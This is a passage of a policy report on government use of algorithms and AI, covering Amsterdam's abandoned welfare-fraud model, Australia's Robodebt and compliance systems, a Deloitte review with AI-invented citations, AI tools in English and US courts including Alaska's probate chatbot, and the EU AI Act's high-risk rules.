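Rutger Groot Wassink, the city executive member responsible for social affairs, told the city council in late November 2023 that he had decided to stop the pilot. He later explained that it would have been very hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". Pilot manager Paul de Koning and others on the team had wanted about 12 more months to test and improve the model. De Koning conceded that the city could not say "definitely" that the model did not discriminate.

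The pilot had also produced more investigations without a better success rate. Applicants were bearing the burden of an experiment that had not yet shown any benefit, which was a stronger reason to stop than the 22% gap. If bias had been the only problem, more testing would have been reasonable, since 1,600 applications may be too few to show whether the model was biased.

Well before the pilot, in autumn 2021, the city presented the plan to its Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body that includes people on welfare. The council persuaded the city to use fewer inputs and drop age as a factor. In March 2022 it asked the city to end the experiment, arguing that screening everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Officials went ahead with approval from the city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte.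 Open Research Amsterdam's *Use cases of citizen participation on AI in Amsterdam*, a page on a city website, credits the council with "valuable input" but does not mention that the council wanted the project to stop.

So the critics could not stop Smart Check themselves. The elected city council had little influence either, because it did not learn of the pilot until the month it was due to begin. But the objections probably made a bad result harder to ignore. Groot Wassink said other parties would have rightly criticised him for continuing, and Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* also mentions growing political pressure.

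Money seems to have been less of an obstacle to abandoning the model than in Britain, where the benefits department has promised billions of pounds in savings. Amsterdam had a forecast that Smart Check would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection, but the joint investigation does not report a binding savings target, a budget cut made in advance or a deadline for full launch. De Koning described the city's attitude as seeing whether the model would work. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on Deloitte, so it had relatively little to write off. It could also return to a screening process that its staff already knew.

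Amsterdam was unusually open with the journalists. It gave them several versions of the model and ran their tests on real data that privacy law prevented it from sharing. The results are imperfect because the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier figures. The city's public register entry for the project is much less useful. It marks Smart Check as out of use but still lists the advantages the city claimed before the pilot, including fairer treatment and better selection. It gives no results from the pilot, so an official in another city could read the entry and conclude that the model had worked.

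### Back to the caseworkers

When Amsterdam stopped Smart Check, it went back to relying on caseworkers, whom its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, found this hard to accept. Jiahao Chen, an AI ethics consultant, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff, and noted that nobody had systematically tried to correct the caseworkers' bias. As with Canada's tax chatbot, withdrawing an unreliable system helps people only if its replacement is better.

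In the pilot, caseworkers did better than the model in at least one respect, sending fewer people to investigators with about the same success rate. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council agreed that the old process also discriminated, but did not see that as a reason to add an algorithm.

Other critics object to risk scoring even if it outperforms people. Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) argues that risk profiling threatens the presumption of innocence and the right to social security, among other rights. De Zwart doubts that a city may legitimately judge people by what others did in the past. He suggested building an algorithm to find residents who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. A mistake by that system would usually harm a resident much less than an unjustified investigation would.

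The city has not given up algorithms in general. In October 2023, weeks before Groot Wassink announced the end of Smart Check, the City of Amsterdam (2023) told its audit office that abandoning algorithms was neither possible nor desirable, and cited cars that scan number plates to check parking payments. But in March 2025 Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, said it would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again.

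The city had also planned to check its staff for bias. *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a draft letter from the City of Amsterdam to councillors from mid-2024, concedes that the city cannot prevent bias because everyone has it. A second official already checked each decision on an application. The city planned to add random checks to those that staff start when something looks suspicious. If staff suspected one group too readily, unusually many of the suspicious cases in that group would turn out to be sound, and the random checks would show how common errors really were.

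It is unclear whether the city carried out this plan. An earlier draft by the City of Amsterdam included a note about possibly citing the Smart Check analysis, which contained figures on the caseworkers' bias, but the later draft does not mention the analysis. The city also promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

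## Australia after the Robodebt scheme

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services (DHS) used the Robodebt scheme to pursue people for benefits it believed it had overpaid. DHS kept the scheme going for almost three years after newspapers began reporting false debts, whereas Amsterdam dropped its fraud model after one pilot. Robodebt was fixed-rule automation, not AI. The software compared two sets of records and applied a formula that officials had chosen, so its errors are evidence about the government, not about what AI can do in late 2026. Australia now wants every federal public servant to have AI tools, but it has not passed the law on automated decisions that the Robodebt inquiry recommended.

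### How averaging created debts

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. The tax office had only the total an employer paid over a longer period, often a full year. Robodebt divided a year's pay by 26 to estimate each fortnight's income, as Information Age's *Crude and cruel* explains, and compared that estimate with what the person had reported.

Suppose someone earns 2,000 Australian dollars a fortnight for half a year, loses the job, and claims benefits for the other half with no income. The benefit is $600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above $150. (The real rules were more complicated.)

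| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income | $2,000 | $0 |
| Averaged income | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit paid | None | $600 |
| Benefit due on the averaged income | Not applicable | $175 |
| Supposed overpayment | None | $425 |

The software calculates a debt of 13 × $425 = $5,525, to which DHS could add a 10% penalty, but the person reported every fortnight correctly and owes nothing. Employers only had to tell the tax office which financial year the pay was for. If this employer had given the right dates, the software would have spread the pay over the first 13 fortnights and found no debt. Even correct dates would not have protected a casual worker whose hours changed from week to week. The department's own data showed that fewer than one in ten recipients had stable fortnightly incomes, according to Carney (2026), in *Australian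 Social Services Scandals*.

In 2022 the government set up a royal commission, a public inquiry with strong legal powers. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), on the legal blog barnoldlaw, reprints the overview of the commission's report. Before Robodebt, DHS staff had reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year and asked employers for exact pay records when necessary. Under Robodebt, DHS sent 20,000 letters a week and left it to recipients to disprove the tax figures. Some needed payslips from five years earlier, although the DHS website had told them to keep payslips for six months.

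DHS launched the full online system in September 2016 without properly evaluating its pilots, in which only about 40% of people had made contact. By late January 2017, DHS had raised debts based on averaged income against 99,404 people, 76% of those in the online system. It could have exposed the error before launch by asking employers for the fortnightly pay of a few hundred people and comparing it with the averages.

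### How officials handled the warnings

The Commission's overview describes a series of warnings from lawyers and charities.

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers at the social services department doubted that averaging was consistent with the law | The proposal to Cabinet left out averaging and said no new law was necessary |
| December 2016 | The Australian Council of Social Service wrote to the minister about inaccurate debts | Ministers defended the scheme and attacked critics in the media |
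| August 2018 | A law firm's draft advice said averaging was not permissible | The social services department never had the advice finalised |
| March 2019 | Government lawyers said averaging could not establish the debt of a woman who had gone to court | DHS chose to recalculate her debt as zero in the hope of ending the case, and sought more advice |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, a senior government lawyer, said averaged data alone could not prove a debt | The government settled the next court case and stopped relying on averages alone |

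Claimants could also appeal to a tribunal, and several tribunal members ruled that an average could not prove a debt. One was Terry Carney, the law professor whose 2026 article gives the data on stable incomes. According to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, DHS did not appeal against his 2017 decisions. DHS corrected the individual cases and kept averaging incomes. First-tier decisions were unpublished, so other claimants could not learn from them. An appeal would have taken the question to a higher tier, where hearings and decisions were public, and could have produced a more authoritative ruling.

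DHS could cite 114 tribunal decisions that had accepted averaging, but the Commission found that those decisions had not considered the relevant law. Appeals also gave a very incomplete picture of the errors. Carney calculates that only one Robodebt in 2,000 reached the tribunal, which would be about 400 of 794,000.

A report by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, made the warnings easier to dismiss. The social services department gave him a new legal opinion that supported averaging as a last resort. It produced its unfavourable 2014 advice only when he pressed for it, then gave him an untrue explanation of why the two opinions differed. His April 2017 report said the system raised accurate debts based on the information available, and ministers cited it as proof that the scheme was lawful.

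### Refunds and two settlements

In November 2019 the Federal Court declared, with the government's consent, that averaged income could not establish that Deanna Amato, a benefit recipient, owed a debt. The minister had already announced that DHS would stop raising debts on averages alone. In 2020 the government promised to refund or cancel every debt that relied even partly on averaging. The Commission put the refunds at $746 million for about 381,000 people and the cancelled debts at $1.751 billion.

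Carney puts the number of people affected at 526,000, while a 2026 court judgment, Beach's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, puts it at about 433,000. Both figures include some people who had been overpaid, although the government calculated their debts unlawfully, so neither is a count of people who owed nothing.

The first class action settlement paid victims $112 million. The Commission then released thousands of documents, many of which the victims' lawyers had never seen. Two class members used the documents to argue that senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further $475 million in compensation and up to $73.5 million in costs.

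Justice Beach approved the new settlement on 23 June 2026. He did not have to decide whether the officials were liable, but he wrote that the lack of a legal basis "certainly became clear by 2017". People who repaid an averaged debt can generally take $1,750 without proving any loss, or submit evidence to seek more. The court expects the last individual payments by July 2028, 13 years after the scheme began.

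The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost of Robodebt at more than $2.4 billion. That figure seems to combine the cancelled debts with the two settlements, so most of it is money the government had no legal right to collect. The Australian Greens' *Robodebt* gives a net cost of $565 million, which it attributes to the Commission. The government had expected to save $1.7 billion over five years, mostly from Robodebt.

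### What Parliament has changed

Parliament has fixed some of the weaknesses that let DHS ignore the tribunal. Carney reports that agencies can no longer hide adverse first-tier decisions from the public, and a new appeals panel can issue more authoritative rulings. The tribunal's leaders must refer systemic problems to ministers or department heads. Under a 2025 law, public servants must actively help the Ombudsman, who also has stronger powers to obtain records.

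These reforms still depend on somebody appealing or complaining. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) had also recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, with a clear route to review, plain-language explanations, and business rules and algorithms that independent experts could examine. It called for a body with the power to audit automated systems for fairness, bias and technical faults, which could have tested income averaging without waiting for a claimant to appeal.

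The government accepted these recommendations at least in principle in November 2023, held a consultation a year later, and in July 2026 gave the Attorney-General the job of developing a framework, according to Pollock's *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies* (2026). It has not yet enacted one, but there are some smaller safeguards. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel tells departments preparing new laws, in its *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), that a computer system needs express legal authority to make decisions under them. From 10 December 2026, privacy policies must include details of automated decisions, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Automated Decision Making* (2025).

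On 7 September 2026 Kate Chaney, an independent MP, introduced a bill that would require human oversight of high-risk automated decisions and a right to fast review. She pointed to an aged care tool that for most of a year had decided how much support older people received, while staff could not override results they believed were wrong. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026) quotes her complaint that a late fix covers only results that are "clearly incorrect". *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026*, a page on the legislation-tracking site OPAX, records no stage after the bill's introduction.

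### The public service AI plan

The government has moved faster on adoption. On 12 November 2025 it published the Digital Transformation Agency's *AI Plan for the Australian Public Service* (2025), which aims at "substantially increasing the use of AI in government". Under the plan, every public servant will get generative AI tools and training, and a central team will speed up priority use cases. Agencies must appoint Chief AI Officers to "drive adoption", a phrase that Startup Daily's *Australian government departments are all getting ‘chief AI officers’* (2025) quotes from the plan. The government set aside $166.4 million over three years for its AI platform and an in-house assistant, GovAI Chat.

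Agencies were slow to make these appointments. By 22 May 2026, 37 of the 104 bodies that had to appoint an officer by 30 June had reported doing so, according to the Department of Finance's *APS AI Plan* (2026).

A revised policy on the responsible use of AI took effect on 15 December 2025. Agencies must write an impact assessment for every use case that meets the policy's criteria. According to ACS (2025), an association of IT professionals, a board or senior executive must take responsibility for each high-risk use, and the agency must review the use every year and report the remaining risks to the Digital Transformation Agency. Early experiments are exempt if they create no privacy or security risks.

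The first new mandatory requirement began on 15 June 2026, and the Digital Transformation Agency (2026) scheduled the rest for December, so it is too early to judge how well agencies comply. Carney calls the arrangements for monitoring and enforcement "murky". A system that only follows fixed rules would probably not count as AI under the policy, a limit that matters after Robodebt. The planned framework for automated decisions could cover such systems, which makes its delay more serious.

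### Automated penalties for jobseekers

Another automated system, the Targeted Compliance Framework, penalises unemployed people who miss appointments or fail to meet other conditions. A first breach can suspend a payment until the person complies. People who break the rules repeatedly lose half of their payment, then all of it, and eventually have their benefit cancelled. Private employment firms report many of the breaches, and jobseekers use an app to show that they have met the conditions.

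In August 2025 the Ombudsman found that the government was running the system unlawfully. Parliament had changed the law so that officials had to consider a person's circumstances before imposing certain penalties, but nobody had updated the software, which still applied them automatically. The system also counted a 28-day deadline from when a person failed to connect with an employment firm, rather than from when they first received notice of the failure, as the law required. Carney cites an estimate that this put about 310,000 people at risk of losing their benefit. Actual permanent losses are much rarer, at around 50 a quarter.

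Suspensions are far more common. About 30% of the 641,135 people subject to the rules in one quarter had a payment suspended. Jobseekers can get the money later, but may be unable to pay for food or rent in the meantime. In a second report, in December 2025, the Ombudsman found that officials overturned a high proportion of the employment firms' decisions. In 61% of the overturned cases, the reason was newly disclosed information, so firms were often penalising people without knowing the relevant facts.

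Carney argues that the government should repair the system in stages over two years or more, because its long contracts with employment firms prevent it from simply switching the system off. But the government stopped the most severe penalties for more than two years, which suggests that it could pause other parts of the system while it fixes them.

### The review with invented references

In December 2024 the employment department hired the consulting firm Deloitte to check whether the penalties system worked as intended. The contract was worth $439,000, according to Storyboard18's *Deloitte to repay Australian govt over flawed $440,000 report aided by AI* (2025). In its report, published in July 2025, Deloitte strongly criticised the system and said it could not give assurance that any part of it complied with the law.

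The academic Christopher Rudge then discovered that the report cited sources that did not exist. It also contained fabricated quotes (Werner, 2025, *Deloitte to Refund Part of $290,000 Government Contract After AI Errors*). Deloitte had used GPT-4o, a 2024 language model, but disclosed this only in a corrected version, according to BusinessNow.mt's *Deloitte caught using hallucinating AI in report for Australian government*. The mistakes are weak evidence about the accuracy of models in late 2026, but they show that neither Deloitte nor the department had checked the references properly before publication.

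Deloitte (2025) apologised and admitted that staff had not followed "appropriate review and oversight processes". It refunded $98,000, about 22% of its fee, according to The Point's *AI has been a flimsy excuse for government laziness, underfunding and secrecy*. The department told the firm that the errors could undermine the report's substance and credibility, and it published further corrections as late as February 2026.

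Deloitte maintains that the errors did not affect its findings. The Ombudsman separately concluded that the system was unlawful, which supports Deloitte's main finding. But outsiders could catch the false references because anyone can look up a book or a court case, while few people can repeat an analysis of the department's software. The department would probably have found the problem by checking a small sample of the references. If one in ten was false, an official who looked up 20 at random would have had an 88% chance of finding at least one false reference.

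In October 2026 the department confirmed that the most severe penalties would resume by the end of the month, with "necessary IT changes" and better training for staff. Brookes (2026), in *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot*, reports that advocates objected that the government had not shown how it had fixed the unfair and unlawful decisions. The department could answer them by rechecking a random sample of recent suspensions and publishing the results.

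## AI in the courts of England and the United States

Christopher Rudge could expose Deloitte's invented references because anyone can look up a book or a court case. Courts depend on similar checking by the lawyers on each side, who gain from finding mistakes in what their opponents and the judge write. But courts and the services around them now use AI to answer people without lawyers and to write notes that no opponent reads.

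### The Ministry of Justice's plan

The Ministry of Justice's *AI action plan for justice* (2025) covers courts, tribunals, prisons and probation in England and Wales. It applies the national AI plan's method of "scan, pilot, scale" over three years from April 2025, if funding allows. The ministry promised all of its more than 90,000 staff a secure AI assistant by December 2025.

| Setting | Uses in the plan |
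|---|---|
| Courts and tribunals | Transcribing hearings, reading paper forms, searching staff guidance, perhaps scheduling cases |
| Judges | Microsoft Copilot for administrative tasks, and possibly summaries and chronologies of case files |
| Probation | Transcribing and summarising meetings, searching case records |
| Prisons | Estimating the risk of violence, planning capacity, tailoring lessons |
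| The public | A chatbot for parents in dispute over arrangements for their children |

The ministry says it will pilot each tool in realistic conditions, choose measures of success at the start, and stop if the results are poor. It lists six kinds of measure: effect on the department's priorities, accuracy, satisfaction, number of users, time saved and value for money. It sets no minimum accuracy. Because the number of users counts as a measure of success, a popular tool can do well on several measures before anyone has measured its accuracy.

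None of the plan's case studies gives an error rate. They report, for example, that AI assistants save staff about 30 minutes a day and that probation officers rated a note-taking tool 4.5 out of 5. A Law Gazette columnist wrote that the plan "talks a good game" and counted 14 uses of "ethic" or "ethics" in it.

### Justice Transcribe

The ministry has gone furthest in probation, where officers supervise people serving sentences in the community or recently released from prison. A tool called Justice Transcribe transcribes and summarises their meetings. The ministry piloted it in 2025 and gave it to all probation officers in February and March 2026, according to Scottish Legal News' *England*. According to the Ministry of Justice's *AI Action Plan Explorer*, the tool had summarised over 1.5 million meetings in 11 months by 14 September.

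The Ministry of Justice has measured only roughly how much time the tool saves. Its plan says that the tool halved note-taking time in the pilot, while a page from its own Justice AI Unit puts the reduction at 75%. The ministry's July *Justice Transcribe report* (2026) assumes a saving of ten minutes a meeting and multiplies this by 1.2 million meetings to get 200,000 hours. It calls the result "illustrative" and warns that the estimate ignores the quality of the summaries.

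In October the National Audit Office published a case study with a larger figure, 450,000 hours saved a year. That figure is a forecast, and the ministry's June report says it is "not a measure of observed time saved". At ten minutes saved per meeting, reaching it would take 2.7 million meetings a year.

Officers told the auditors that their records had improved, and officers are better placed than most human reviewers to check the summaries because they heard the conversation. But counts of meetings and hours don't measure how often a summary is wrong. If 1% of the summaries contained a serious mistake, 15,000 meetings would be affected. Probation records can influence a decision to send someone back to prison, and that person may never see the summary.

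Social workers use similar tools. Hilborne (2026), in *Family justice "at risk from AI transcription tools"*, reported a warning that the tools were "impacting the integrity of written documents" and posed "significant risks" for family justice. A parent whose child may go into care usually has a lawyer, who will read the social worker's statement closely. But the lawyer was not at the meeting and, unless the social worker kept a recording, may have only the parent's memory to check the written record against.

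### What ministers cannot order

Ministers cannot tell a judge how to decide a case, although they can choose the software that probation officers use. The law requires ministers to uphold the independence of the judiciary. It also makes the Lord Chief Justice, the most senior judge in England and Wales, responsible for judges' training and guidance. The ministry therefore has to persuade judges to use AI, though its control of the budget gives it some leverage. For example, if it stops paying for human transcripts, judges who are free to refuse AI transcripts will have little real choice.

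HM Courts & Tribunals Service (HMCTS), which runs the courts day to day, answers to ministers and senior judges. In April 2026 HMCTS (2026) said it was exploring AI for transcription, case summaries, search and anonymisation, and that AI would not replace judicial decisions. One of the nine principles in HMCTS's *Using artificial intelligence to improve justice services* (2026) bars AI from making decisions where fair justice and judicial independence require human oversight. That principle rules out an AI judge, but it gives less protection if an AI summary omits an important document and a human judge then decides the case without it.

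The judiciary of England and Wales issued guidance on AI in December 2023 and has since revised it. The 2025 version says AI can be useful for summarising text and administrative work, but judges must check its output and remain personally responsible for everything issued in their name. They must not enter confidential information into public chatbots. The guidance advises against using chatbots for legal analysis, or for research that the judge cannot verify. Judges do not generally have to disclose their preparatory work, so the parties may not know whether AI summarised their evidence.

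Computer Weekly's *Lammy announces AI legal assistants for Crown Courts at London Tech Week* (2026) reports that in June 2026 David Lammy, the deputy prime minister, announced AI legal assistants for the Crown Court, which tries serious crimes and has a record backlog. According to Scottish Legal News, the ministry will test AI for analysing case material, doing legal research and identifying cases that are ready for trial. These tasks are much closer to judging than drafting emails is, and the EU's AI law treats some uses of this kind as high-risk. Legal research was also one of the concerns in the 2025 guidance, though an assistant that searches a reliable legal database should be safer than a public chatbot.

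In September the minister Sarah Sackman said the courts could not stay "stuck in the analogue age" while big London law firms used the latest AI (Rose, 2026, *Courts cannot be left behind in AI rush, says minister*). She has a point, because defendants and victims both suffer when a trial is years away. A month later the incoming Master of the Rolls, who heads civil justice, promised that judges would be "cautious but positive" (Rose, 2026, *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*).

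Judges in the immigration and asylum tribunal have already helped to test an AI tool in a 12-week pilot. It transcribed hearings and spoken judgments to help them write their decisions. The ministry called the early findings encouraging but gave no error rate. In June 2026, Computer Weekly described a transcription tool as still on trial there. A misheard date could make a truthful asylum seeker's account look inconsistent. If the tribunal gives the transcript to both sides, the asylum seeker's lawyer can point out the mistake before the judge relies on it.

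### Alaska's probate chatbot

Alaska's state courts spent more than 15 months on a chatbot they had expected to finish in three, largely because it kept giving wrong answers in tests. The Alaska Virtual Assistant answers questions about probate, the court process for passing on a dead person's property. According to NBC News' *Alaska's court system built an AI chatbot. It didn’t go smoothly* (2026), Stacey Marz, who runs the court system's administration, wanted a cheap equivalent of the state's family law helpline, where court employees give free guidance. The National Center for State Courts, a nonprofit, provided an initial grant, and the company LawDroid built the chatbot.

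AVA searches the court's own web pages for relevant passages, and a language model then writes an answer from them. During development, the model sometimes added information that wasn't in those passages. When testers asked where to get legal help, it suggested the alumni network of Alaska's law school, but Alaska has no law school. Aubrie Souza, a consultant on the project, said every model the team tried made up information like this. Early versions also offered so many condolences that test users found them annoying.

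Marz said she usually launches a basic version of a new system and improves it later. But she required AVA to be "100% accurate" because a grieving family might act on a wrong answer and lose money or property.

The team wrote 91 test questions, although Court Leader's *AVA Test Questions* (2026) lists only 89. Some are routine, such as how to sell a dead parent's house. Others depend on local circumstances, such as whether an heir can lease out a fishing permit. A few check how AVA responds to requests outside its subject, including "Can you represent me?" and "My husband hits me."

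According to the Court Leader's Advantage Podcast (2026), team members put each question to AVA, recorded the answer and judged its accuracy and clarity, and LawDroid then made corrections. A full round took too long because people had to grade every answer, so the team cut the list to 16 questions. They chose some that AVA had previously got wrong, some that were complicated and some that users would probably ask often.

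### What 16 questions can show

If AVA answered all 16 questions correctly, and they were a random sample of users' questions, the court could conclude only that the error rate was below about 17%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If AVA answered 89 out of 89 correctly, the limit would be about 3%.

Neither list is a random sample. The short one is harder than average in one respect, because it includes questions that AVA had failed. But LawDroid had corrected AVA after seeing its answers, so a perfect score would mainly be evidence that the known mistakes were gone, and much weaker evidence about questions the team had not thought of. The short list published by Court Leader also leaves out fishing permits, violent husbands and requests for representation, though a bad answer to a victim of violence could be more dangerous than any mistake about probate.

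A short list is still useful for catching old errors that return when LawDroid changes the model. The company's founder, Tom Martin, expects to make regular checks for this reason. To estimate the error rate, though, the court would need to grade AVA's answers to a sample of real questions. It can take that sample from the transcripts it now keeps of people's questions and AVA's answers.

The court eventually launched AVA without meeting a standard of 100% accuracy, which no test could have proved. Marz said the team had given up on the goal of AVA matching the court's human staff because some of its answers were inaccurate or incomplete. AVA went public in January 2026 with a warning that it "may make mistakes". According to the Alaska Court System's *Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA)*, it gives no legal advice, covers no other area of law, and links each answer to the court pages behind it.

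This was a sensible compromise. The links let a careful user check what AVA has written, and without it, people who cannot afford a lawyer may get no help. However, the links do not show when an answer has left out a step. Butler (2026), in *When courts meet GenAI*, notes that people without lawyers may not have the experience to recognise what is missing.

Nobody outside the court seems to have imposed a launch date, which made it much easier for the court to wait. In the Medicare pilot, by contrast, CMS refused to postpone the start when one vendor reported that its software was incomplete.

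AVA remains on the court's website. The court says it may let outside organisations audit the answers and publish a report, but it does not appear to have published any accuracy figures since the launch.

### Two withdrawn federal orders

In July 2025 two US federal judges withdrew rulings after the litigants pointed out serious errors. Henry Wingate, in Mississippi, had issued an order on 20 July that paused a state law against diversity programmes in public schools. According to MeriTalk, the order named plaintiffs and defendants who were not parties to the case, misquoted the law, and cited statements from four people unconnected to the case. Julien Neals, in New Jersey, had attributed statements to the defendants that they never made.

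Many lawyers suspected AI use, but the judges confirmed it only after Chuck Grassley, the Republican chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to them in October. He asked whether they or their staff had used generative AI or entered confidential case information into it. He also asked them to restore the original orders to the public record, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges’ Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*.

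Wingate replied that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, "strictly as a foundational drafting assistant", according to Broadband Breakfast's *As Judges Admit AI Drafted Faulty Orders, Sen. Grassley Demands Oversight* (2025). Neals blamed a law school intern. Reuters' *2 federal judges say use of AI led to errors* (2025) reports that both judges said the rulings had skipped their usual review, and FedScoop adds that staff entered the drafts on the court record before anyone had reviewed them. Yet both judges signed the final rulings, according to The Washington Times (2025), and a signature is supposed to mean that the judge has read and approved the text.

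These cases show that a rule requiring human review can fail because people skip the review, but they don't show that careful reviewers overlook AI errors. Anyone who knew the case could have found the mistakes easily, and a quick comparison with the list of parties would have exposed some of Wingate's.

Wingate now requires a second, independent review of every draft and has staff attach printed copies of all the cases it cites. Neals has banned his clerks and interns from drafting with AI and introduced several levels of review, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*. Checking the printed cases would expose an invented precedent, but probably not the wrong parties or the four unrelated witnesses, so the second review is the more useful safeguard. Neals's ban is simple but may be hard to enforce as search engines and word processors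 add AI.

The Administrative Office of the US Courts, which supports federal judges, issued interim guidance on 31 July 2025, within days of the withdrawals. The Office describes the guidance as "general, non-technical suggestions". It allows courts to use and experiment with AI but warns against delegating central judicial work, such as deciding cases. It also advises users to check all AI output independently and consider whether to disclose that they used AI. Each court can set its own policy.

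In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*, Grassley urged the judiciary to go beyond suggestions and adopt formal rules. The White House cannot supply these rules because OMB's memoranda bind executive agencies, not courts. Judicial independence therefore exempts federal judges from both the order to adopt AI and its safeguards.

### Who notices the mistake

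Lawyers caught the errors in Wingate's order within 11 days. The state's lawyers knew the law he had paused, had the case file and wanted to overturn the ruling. This is adversarial checking, in which people look for errors because they expect to benefit from finding them. Few other users of government AI have their work checked by people with this much knowledge and motivation.

| AI output | Who normally reads it | How a mistake might surface |
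|---|---|---|
| Draft of a judge's order | Lawyers for both sides | A lawyer compares it with the case file |
| Chatbot's answer about probate | One person, often without a lawyer | A clerk rejects a form, or a relative objects |
| Summary of a probation meeting | The probation officer | The officer remembers the meeting differently |
| Summary of evidence for a judge | The judge | The written judgment contains an obvious mistake |

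One of AVA's test questions is "Which creditors do I pay first?" A person who follows a wrong answer may pay a credit card company before the tax authorities and run out of money. The error stays hidden if nobody complains, and if the tax authorities complain months later, that person may have to pay them personally and may not connect the bill with the chatbot.

Opposing lawyers also miss mistakes, and a lawyer who spots one that helps the client has little reason to mention it. If AI leaves a document out of a judge's summary, the judgment may still read well, and the losing side may conclude that the judge found the document unconvincing. Checking also costs money, and when both sides represent themselves, neither may know how to look up a precedent. Even in Mississippi, the check came only after the faulty order had taken effect.

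The courts therefore most need their own tests where no opposing party checks the AI's output. AVA underwent extensive tests before its launch, but an audit afterwards is only a possibility. When judges use AI privately, the guidance in both countries relies mainly on them to find its mistakes.

### Older and newer models

Language models have improved greatly since these errors occurred. AVA's developers tested ChatGPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Thomson Reuters, and the two judges' staff used tools from mid-2025. In January 2026, NBC News reported that invented answers had become less of a threat than they were even several months earlier. In an older example from Canada, a legal chatbot in British Columbia improved from 70% to 90% accuracy when its developers moved it to GPT-4o, a 2024 model, according to the Cyberjustice Laboratory's *AI as a Gateway to Justice*.

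Current models are much better than earlier ones at finding a cited case, opening it and comparing a quotation with the original. A clerk who used one properly in late 2026 would be far less likely to produce an order like Wingate's. AVA's mistake about a law school is also weak evidence of how a chatbot using a current model would answer.

Public bodies can also test on a much larger scale than Alaska did. Britain's Government Digital Service ran two public pilots of GOV.UK Chat, a chatbot that the Ministry of Justice hopes to adapt. The service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that more than 10,000 people asked the chatbot 26,000 questions and that the team measured its accuracy.

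Better models may also make human review harder to sustain. If one draft in 100 contains an error, a clerk who checks 20 of them has an 18% chance of encountering at least one. Most clerks would therefore find nothing, and could easily decide that the next 20 do not need checking.

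## The European Union's AI push and its delayed rules

In October 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, urged public bodies to consider AI first when solving a problem. Six weeks later it proposed postponing the rules that would require public bodies to show how reliable their most consequential AI is. The postponement became law in July 2026. As a result, a benefits office that buys a model in late 2026 may not have to follow those rules until August 2030.

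### The "AI first policy"

The European Commission's *Apply AI Strategy* (2025) covers industry as well as government, and draws about €1 billion from existing EU programmes. It encourages organisations to adopt an "AI first policy" while weighing the benefits and risks. The strategy is milder than the US order because the Commission sets no deadline and cannot require a national benefits office to buy AI. But the Commission asks member states to align their own AI strategies with this one, and plans to add "AI first" guidance to the European Interoperability Framework, its advice on making public digital services work together.

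The Commission is preparing a toolbox of reusable AI software for public administrations, including courts, and will fund up to four pilots of generative AI. Like the British government, it hopes public purchases will help local AI companies.

In a Commission survey, 52% of public managers said their administration already used at least one AI solution. A new AI Observatory will track AI's impact, wider trends and changes in the labour market. The Commission will use the findings to propose a target for AI investment, but the strategy contains no target for accuracy.

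### Which systems are high-risk

The AI Act is binding law and entered into force in August 2024. It sets extra requirements for high-risk AI, including the uses listed in its Annex III. One listed use is deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits and services, or granting, reducing, revoking or reclaiming them. It is less clear whether this covers a model that only selects claims for investigation, since an agency could argue that its staff, not the model, evaluate eligibility.

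For courts, the list covers tools that help a judge research the facts and the law or apply the law to a case. The legal research assistant that Britain plans for the Crown Court would probably be covered if Britain were in the EU. A transcription tool probably would not be, and neither would a chatbot like Alaska's, which helps the public rather than the judge.

The Act applies only to software that "infers" how to produce its output, according to the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* warns that some automated decision systems fall outside this definition. Robodebt's software followed fixed rules, so the Act probably would not have covered it.

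Tax administration is not on the list. Law enforcement is, but under Recital 59, one of the explanatory notes at the start of the Act, tools for the administrative proceedings of tax and customs authorities should not count as law enforcement. A model that selects tax returns for audit is therefore not normally high-risk, though one built for criminal tax investigations may be. The classification depends more on what a model is used for than on which agency uses it. The Dutch tax administration paid the childcare benefits in the scandal that preceded Smart Check, and a model for deciding those benefits would be covered. It is hard to see why a wrongly frozen tax refund should get less protection than a wrongly frozen benefit, since both can leave a family without money for rent.

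### The exemption in Article 6(3)

A supplier can exempt a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it does not materially influence decisions. The system must meet at least one of four conditions, which activeMind.legal reproduces:

- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of work that a person has already completed;
- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person reviews it properly;
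- it does preparatory work for an assessment.

The supplier makes this judgement itself, according to the law firm Freshfields. Turning unstructured data into structured data is one example of a narrow procedural task. The US health department used a similar argument to exempt one of its Palantir tools.

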